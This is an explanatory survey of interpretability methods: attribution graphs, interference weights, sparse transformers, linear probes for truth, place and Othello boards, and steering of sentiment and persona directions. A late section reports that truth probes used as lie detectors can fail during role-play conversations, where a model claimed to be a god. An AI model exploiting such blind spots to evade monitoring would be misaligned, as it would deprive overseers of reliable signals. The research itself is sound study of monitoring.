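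The model needs these intermediate features because a feature that reads the two numbers separately from the stream can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A feature's input is a linear function of what it reads, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 would therefore also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, which don't equal 5.

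Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of some features' activations. When they did this to the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which fits the account of separate paths.

The error terms guarantee that the modified model gives the original output on its prompt, so the matching output isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Without error terms or freezing, the best replacement for the 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original only about half the time. When the researchers perturbed the 18-layer model and its modified version in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. The graphs are therefore better treated as hypotheses about how the model processes a prompt, to be checked by intervention.

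### Where the attention came from

Freezing attention means an attribution graph shows what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the matching step that makes induction interesting. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how the model identified B as correct.

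Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A head's score is linear in the stream vector at each of its two positions, so if we write both vectors as sums of features, the score splits into pairs:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} z_a(i)\, z_b(j)\; f_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_b + \text{bias and error terms}$$

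Here $z_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at the query position, $z_b(j)$ is the activation of feature $b$ at the key position, and $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the features' vectors. If a pair of features has activations 2 and 3 and the matrix gives the pair a weight of 0.5, it adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score.

To find out which heads mattered for a prompt, they also had to split each edge of the graph by head. This is impractical between distant layers because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially, so they used SAE features at every layer of the stream to make each edge span only one layer. However, this makes the effects of features through MLP layers nonlinear.

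In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, but error terms hid how the model computed those features.

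In another case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but it didn't seem to do this.

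Splitting the score doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because the softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all the others too. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead analyze the same scores by looking for low-dimensional subspaces in which query and key features align.

### From one prompt to all of them

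Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. The virtual weights between transcoder features don't depend on the prompt, so in principle we could read the general algorithm from them. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

They attributed this to superposition, which makes features overlap even when they are never active on the same text. Two such features can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects anything. These accidental connections are called *interference weights*.

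One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how active $i$ is when $j$ is active too:

$$V_{ij}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. A variant that also takes account of how active $j$ is gave the game feature a much more sensible list of connections. But it ranked some tiny virtual weights highly because the two features often occurred together. Such scores also miss inhibition. If feature $i$ always switches $j$ off, the two are never active together, and the score is zero however important the connection is.

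### Every virtual weight in a tiny model

These results suggested that interference was the problem but didn't show that any particular weight was useless. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this in a one-layer transformer small enough to examine weight by weight. The model has four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP layer with a 4,096-feature transcoder and kept the transcoder's error as a separate term, so the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

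The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and the context 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. Multiplying out the matrices gives six kinds of connection:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21 |
| Input to transcoder feature | 21 |
| Transcoder feature to logit | 17 |
| Input to logit, through each head | 84 |
| Input to transcoder feature, through each head | 84 |
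| Pair of inputs to attention score, in each head | 105 |

The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded one has about 331 million virtual weights.

Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, the estimate is

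$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in the loss when they remove it. Removing the weight lowers the logit of $j$ by $sw$, which multiplies the softmax's denominator by $1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})$. The loss changes by the logarithm of that factor, plus $sw$ whenever $j$ is the correct next token:

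$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j\ \text{is correct})\big]$$

A negative value means that the model would predict better without the weight.

Large weights don't necessarily score highly on either measure, because the scores are averages over the texts in which the input token occurs. For example, a large weight to a token that never comes next can score lower than a smaller weight from the same input token to a token that often does.

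| | Implausible token | Plausible token |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 |
| Probability the model gives it | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| How often it comes next | never | 20% |
| Effectiveness | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Helpfulness | −0.00009 | 0.065 |

The larger weight does only slight harm, because other contributions already make the token so unlikely that the extra weight hardly changes its probability.

The tiny model contains a weight like this. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the last token, "E", follows "IN". But its largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

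This is good evidence that interference weights exist in trained transformers. The connection runs directly from one token to another, so it can't be an artefact of the transcoder. If training had set each virtual weight separately, making this one large would not have reduced the loss.

Size is sometimes a useful guide. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful and easy to understand. They raised the logits of the fragments from which the model builds Chinese characters and lowered those of tokens such as " European". Effectiveness is also an imperfect guide. Some of the most effective weights of a feature for the ends of French words were harmful. Across a sample of 1,111 weights, only helpful ones reached the highest levels of effectiveness, while moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones.

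### Why pruning wasn't enough

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them could leave a small, readable algorithm. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 *nats* (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. For comparison, the model's loss on new text was 3.38. Performance was much worse when they kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters.

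Measuring the helpfulness of every weight would have taken too much computation even for this model, so they took a random sample of 7,765. They found that 47.6% of the sampled weights were helpful on average over a billion tokens. If that share holds for the whole model, about 158 million weights help at least a little. Some of these estimates can't be distinguished from zero, but the clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample.

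The number of weights is much smaller if we keep only the most helpful ones. The authors estimate that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the summed helpfulness, and 13.6% would preserve 99%. These sums treat weights as independent, although removing many at once can have effects that removing each alone doesn't. Even 2.4% of the 331 million weights is about 8 million, nearly three times as many as the original model has.

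They conclude that solving this requires a better basis, meaning a different choice of units for describing the model, and that a better way of scoring the weights is unlikely to solve it. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word, 1,000 can begin one, and each token in the first group makes each token in the second more likely by the same amount. Describing this token by token takes a million helpful weights. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes one weight between the two units, plus 2,000 to record which tokens belong to which group.

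It is not known whether such a basis exists for the whole model. One way to look for it is *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights into simple components that are each needed on only a few inputs. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference with this method, because its components also communicate through the stream.

### Training models with few weights

One could train a model to be sparse from the start instead of searching for a sparse description of an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

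This constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the coordinates would turn a matrix of mostly zeros into a dense one. Individual coordinates can therefore have meanings, and often do.

To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it with everything else fixed at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has only 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, which copies the quote type to the end of the string.

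Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers could predict from this that long lists would cause errors, since two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

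Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became more likely to choose the other quotation mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

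### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main finding about circuit size on English sentences but found that the circuits often didn't match what the model was doing. One test used the nonsense task of following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The pruning method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

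Some circuits also worked differently from the full model. In one, a head that normally attends to the name instead spread its attention evenly over the text. The circuit did not need the attention pattern because it kept only value signals that were near zero on all tokens except the name.

The most serious failure was that many circuits did not generalise. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the complete model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability of almost zero. The kind of circuit the method found could depend on the random seed.

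Normalisation contributes to the problem. Deleting most of a model shortens the final residual stream vector, so normalisation enlarges the effect of whatever remains. Freezing the normalisation scale at its original value made the circuits much larger but didn't reliably make them generalise better.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori set deleted parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted errors in the complete model, a kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. So we can't dismiss all circuits from sparse models, but finding a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough evidence that the model uses that circuit.

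*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models, including Pythia-70m.

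## What do linear probes show about what models represent?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders produce features that researchers then have to interpret. With a linear probe, the researcher chooses a property first and trains the probe on labelled examples of it. This directly tests whether the property is linearly readable, but the result depends on how the researcher defined the property and on the training examples.

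### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents the truth of simple statements. We run it on labelled examples, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false). For each one, we save the residual stream vector $h$ at some layer, usually at the last token, where attention may have gathered information from the whole statement. *Logistic regression* then looks for a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

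$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The language model itself doesn't change. If the property is a number, such as a latitude, we can use *ridge regression*, which fits $w \cdot h + b$ to the number and penalises large weights.

We have to score the probe on examples it wasn't trained on, because a probe on a stream with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 weights and can usually fit any labels on that many training examples. The simplest score is accuracy. Another is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every pair backwards. When the probe predicts a number instead of a label, researchers often report $R^2$, the share of the number's variance that the predictions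 explain.

### Two directions from the same data

We can also get a direction without fitting a classifier, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why this *difference in means* can differ from the fitted probe's direction. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 0), with a coefficient of 1 for true and −1 for false, and an unrelated feature along (0.6, 0.8), with a coefficient of 1 or −1.

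| | Other feature at 1 | Other feature at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| False | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−1.6, −0.8) |

If all four cases are equally common, the two groups' averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means recovers the direction in which the model writes truth. Logistic regression instead moves towards the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. That boundary gives the direction (1, −0.75), which cancels the other feature and is the same reading direction as in the earlier example with these two vectors.

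The fitted probe is better for classifying statements. If the other feature's coefficient fell to −2, a true statement would be at (−0.2, −1.6), and the difference in means would misclassify it. But the difference in means is a better estimate of the writing direction, as long as the other feature is balanced across true and false statements. If that feature's coefficient were always 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the difference would be (3.2, 1.6), a mixture of the two features. In the larger models Marks and Tegmark tested, the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well, but adding the difference in means to the activations usually changed the model's answers more.

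### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, with one token for each square. The model never saw a board or the rules. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

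Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were right at most 80% of the time, not much better than the 73% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached 98%, compared with 75% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. Their linear probes for whether a disc was black or white also did poorly. But probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") were 91% accurate even at the first layer they probed, and accuracy rose to 99.6%.

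These results fit together because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | black | white |
| Yours | white | black |

Suppose the model stores ownership as $m$ (1 for mine, −1 for yours) and the turn as $p$ (1 for black, −1 for white). The disc is black when the product $mp$ is 1, so $(m, p)$ is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for black and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for white. Each pair of cases adds up to (0, 0), so any linear function has the same average on black as on white and can't separate them. A non-linear probe can compute the product, which would explain why Li and colleagues' probes succeeded. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, so it does better than guessing.

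To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 positions. They turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at successive layers. They then counted errors in the model's top predictions, which were either legal moves on the edited board that were missing or illegal moves that were included. The edit reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10, about as low as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts the activations by gradient descent. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave an average of 0.02 errors.

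From about the middle of the game, the model often settled on the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in these positions, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways of finding legal moves, only some of which use the full board.

Later work has extended the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report that an unsupervised method matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that many architectures learn the board,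 but less direct evidence about whether they represent it linearly.

### Does the choice of feature make the hypothesis unfalsifiable?

The same activations counted as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis in 2022 and for it in 2023. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a feature that seems natural to people may not be the one the model uses. Their example is a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and squared distance might be the more natural feature for a model that calculates gravity.

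Because of this flexibility, defenders of the hypothesis can respond to any failed linear probe by saying that the researcher chose the wrong feature. If they always do this, the hypothesis becomes true by definition, just as it does when a feature is defined as a direction.

This objection applies less to the Othello case than to most. The new labels, "mine" and "yours", are simple categories that anyone could have proposed from the rules, since the rules treat the two players alike. The labels also led to correct predictions about other parts of the model, such as that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. But this success doesn't show that every failed probe has missed a linear feature. The claim that this model represents black and white linearly was testable, and it was false.

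### Controls

A high score can come from the probe, the data or the input tokens, and researchers use different controls for each. To see how much a probe can memorise, we can shuffle the labels and train it again. It should then do no better than chance on new examples. But if each city has one random label and appears in several sentences, a probe can learn to recognise the cities and recall their labels. A high score on new sentences about the same cities would then show memorisation. To prevent this, we can put all the sentences about a city in either the training data or the test data.

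Probing an untrained model shows how much of a probe's score comes from information already in the input, since even random layers preserve some of it. In the Othello experiment, linear probes on the untrained network reached 73% accuracy. The gap between the trained and untrained models' scores is therefore more informative than the trained model's score alone, but a baseline that is too low exaggerates it. Nanda and colleagues' probes on an untrained network reached only about 35%, well below the 62% from always guessing each square's most common state, so comparing a trained model with them makes it look better than it should.

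Comparing a linear probe with a non-linear one tests whether the linear probe misses information. If the non-linear probe does much better, either the representation isn't linear or, as in Othello, the researcher chose the wrong feature. But an expressive probe may itself compute the property from simpler information in the activations, so its success doesn't show that the model computed it.

A further control is to test on topics that the probe never saw in training. This helps reveal probes that rely on a correlated property. Suppose we train a probe for truth on sentences such as those in the first two rows:

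| Sentence | True? | Closely associated names? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

A probe that detects only whether the two names are associated gets every training sentence right but every sentence in the last two rows wrong. Testing it only on new cities wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the true sentences would still be the ones with associated names.

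If a probe passes these tests, a single linear function can recover the property from the activations at a particular layer, for the kinds of text tested. This shows that the model forms a representation of the property, but not that it uses the representation. Even with a high score, the probe may be detecting another property that coincides with the labels in every test, and its weights may not be the direction in which the model writes the feature. Lee and colleagues add that developers keep replacing the models under study, and that a result for one model may not hold for the next.

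### Truth and falsehood

Marks and Tegmark applied several of these controls to the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To choose where to probe, they swapped activations between a true and a false statement and looked for positions where this changed the model's judgement. One such position was the end of the statement, including the full stop.

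The probes transferred well between some different topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. Larger models also seemed to have a more general truth direction. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

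A probe could also succeed by detecting how probable a text is, since true statements are often more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on non-factual text that ended in a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative, such as statements with "not". For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. So the models linearly represent some information about truth beyond how probable a text is. But the true statements were so uncontroversial that a probe trained to separate them from false ones could be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed instead of whether it is true.

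### Do truth directions transfer?

Later studies found narrower limits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, as we would expect from a probe that detects association. In the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

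In 2024, Bürger and colleagues found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, the general one, separates true from false whether or not a statement is negated, and the other reverses when the statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction explains more of the truth-related variance at layer 7 (about 0.38 against 0.1). The two explain equal amounts at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied, and the general direction dominates in later layers. The two-dimensional result may therefore describe a stage in the computation rather than the model's final representation of truth.

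Truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Probes transferred less well to tasks with more steps. Asking the model to judge correctness changed the probe's direction and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It counts transfer as successful if AUROC exceeds 0.5, which is a low threshold because 0.5 is chance level. Poulis and colleagues describe its results as strong for simple logical changes to a statement and weaker for difficult question-answering datasets.

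In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a probe can predict if the model's own answer is correct. Using Qwen 2.5 7B and seven datasets, they found that probes transferred between similar sets of trivia questions but usually failed to transfer between different kinds of task, such as trivia and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5, and the pairs with lower similarity tended to transfer worse.

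Azizian and colleagues conclude that truth has a separate, nearly orthogonal direction for each task. The transfer failures matter to anyone who wants to use one probe everywhere, but this geometric conclusion goes too far. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017, so a value of 0.4 would be a large overlap. The directions of fitted probes also depend on what else varies in the data. In the earlier example, truth lay along (1, 0), but the probe was (1, −0.75) because the other feature lay along (0.6, 0.8). If another dataset's distracting feature lay along (0.6, −0.8), the fitted probe would be (1, 0.75), with truth still along (1, 0).

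The cosine similarity between these two probes is only 0.28, although the model writes truth in the same direction both times. The first probe also fails to transfer to the second dataset, where a true statement can have the activation (0.4, 0.8), for which the first probe outputs −0.2. The difference in means is (2, 0) in both datasets, so comparing differences in means would be a better test of whether the model stores truth differently in each task, provided that the datasets balance other features.

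### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and works of art. They used probes to predict coordinates or dates from the residual stream at the last token. The table shows $R^2$ on new examples for the 70-billion-parameter model, using linear probes and non-linear probes with 256 neurons.

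| Data | Linear | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The non-linear probes did almost no better than the linear ones, which suggests that linear probes miss little. However, some non-linear probes did worse, even though they should be able to approximate a linear probe closely. They may have overfitted, so we can't be sure that they found all the non-linear information.

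Even when a probe produces a good map of the world, the geography might come from the probe's training labels instead of the model. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no representation of latitude. A probe can give the France direction a weight of 46, the Kenya direction a weight of 0, and so on. It would then place every city at its country's average latitude and get a high $R^2$.

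To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data, so the probe had learned more than a list of countries. It tended to put missing countries in the right direction from other places but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location, because activation directions for larger regions could give the same result. The evidence for time is stronger, because leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

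Leaving one type of entity out of a probe's training data raised its error on that type. For places in the world, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147, so most of what the probe learned applied to other kinds of place. The error rose more for art and entertainment, from 0.159 to 0.271, where the probe had to transfer between books, films and songs. Putting ten random tokens before a name also noticeably lowered the probes' scores.

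*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data to look for multiple functions of time or place that a linear probe can predict. At layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, it found several for release date, which together trace a curve through the residual stream. A linear probe can therefore predict dates well even if the model doesn't store them along a single straight line.

### Changes during a conversation

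Most of these tests use short, isolated texts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied longer contexts in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each answer in turn, and trained a probe to tell from the activations at "Yes" or "No" whether that answer was factual.

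They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few examples, the probe's readings reversed. So the probe had apparently learned to read which answer was appropriate, which in ordinary prompts is also the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues then retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify the facts in both contexts. They summarised its readings $\phi$ with the margin

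$$\sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the other one. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual.

Even the improved probe failed in some conversations. In one, the assistant discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. The model's answers changed too:

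| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts (either conversation) | 99% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The direction still worked for general facts, so it doesn't seem to have lost its meaning altogether. More likely, the model's representations of particular answers moved along that direction to match the role the model was playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. These results are compatible with linear representation, but they undermine the assumption that a probe trained on short prompts will keep tracking what is true.

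This is a problem for using probes as lie detectors, because a probe may classify a false claim as factual in just the kind of conversation where we would want a warning. It isn't clear how common the problem is. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and found a weaker effect in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and little change in the 4-billion-parameter one. They reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the harder questions too unreliably for the other tests. Because they supplied each answer before reading the activations, the experiment can't show whether the factuality direction influences which answer the model gives.

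## Do interventions show that models use linear directions?

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the vector while the model runs and measure how the output changes, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

### Three ways to change a vector

Let $h$ be a residual stream vector and $v$ a direction of length one that we think represents a property, such as whether a film review is positive. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

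$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

*Projecting out* removes whatever component $h$ has along the direction:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\, v$$

*Swapping*, also called directional patching, needs two inputs, A and B. It gives A's vector the component that B's vector has:

$$h_A' = h_A + (v \cdot h_B - v \cdot h_A)\, v$$

Suppose the direction is (1, 0), a positive review A has the vector (2, 1) and a negative review B has (−2, 3).

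| Change to A's vector | Result | Prediction if the model uses the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Add −3 times the direction | (−1, 1) | The output becomes more negative, and larger multiples have a larger effect |
| Project the direction out | (0, 1) | The model can't tell that the review is positive |
| Swap in B's component | (−2, 1) | The model treats the review as negative |

In each case, the same change along a random direction should have little effect.

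These experiments support different conclusions. Steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, though they may respond only at strengths that never occur naturally. Projecting the direction out tests whether the model depends on it, though self-repair can hide the dependence. Swapping gives the component a value it has on a real input.

Projecting out a feature's direction can also fail to remove the feature when directions overlap. In the earlier example, the activation (5, 4) was 2 times $f_1$ = (1, 0) plus 5 times $f_2$ = (0.6, 0.8), and its dot product with (1, −0.75) gave the first coefficient, 2. Projecting out $f_1$ leaves (0, 4), whose dot product is −3 instead of 0, because the projection also removed part of the $f_2$ term. Subtracting 2 times $f_1$ instead leaves (3, 4), which correctly gives 0. So a model may behave oddly after a projection because the feature has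 an unusual value, not because it is missing.

### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used all three interventions on GPT-2 and Pythia models. They looked for a sentiment direction using template sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". Some of their methods, including difference in means and logistic regression, use only the activations. Another, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns the direction along which swapping activations most changes the model's answer. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions found by different methods all had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.73.

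They then tested directions learned from the templates on sentences from real film reviews. They made 460 pairs of phrases that Pythia-1.4b had classified correctly and swapped the sentiment component in a single layer. The table shows how often this reversed the model's answer at each method's best layer.

| Method | Template sentences | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
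| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

All the learned directions did far better than a random one, so the model uses something along them. But the directions found from activations alone reversed fewer than a fifth of the answers on real reviews. DAS's success rate fell to 49.0% when it could use two dimensions and 39.4% when it could use three. A larger subspace can include the smaller one, so this drop probably means DAS overfitted to the templates.

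To test whether a model needs the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues projected it out of Pythia-2.8b's activations at every token and layer. On reviews that the model had originally classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give about 50%, and projecting out random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Projecting out the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, so the model had apparently collected sentiment information at the commas and used it later.

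In the steering experiment, a model continued a review that began with praise. As the researchers added larger negative multiples of the direction, the continuations became gradually more negative but stayed fairly coherent.

Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this question by comparing positive and negative descriptions of the same event while varying how the text uses the sentiment.

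### Character traits and emotions

Researchers have since applied similar methods to larger models and to other concepts, including refusal, character traits and emotions.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference between a chat model's usual helpful persona and other characters it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate, with five prompts for each role. They computed the *Assistant Axis* for each model by averaging the middle-layer activations for each role and subtracting the mean of these averages from the average for the model's default persona.

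Steering slightly away from the Assistant end of the axis made the models more willing to fully adopt a role and stop identifying as an AI. Steering further often produced a mystical or theatrical style. The axis was also close to the direction along which the roles varied most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model, so it isn't only a product of comparing the default persona with everything else.

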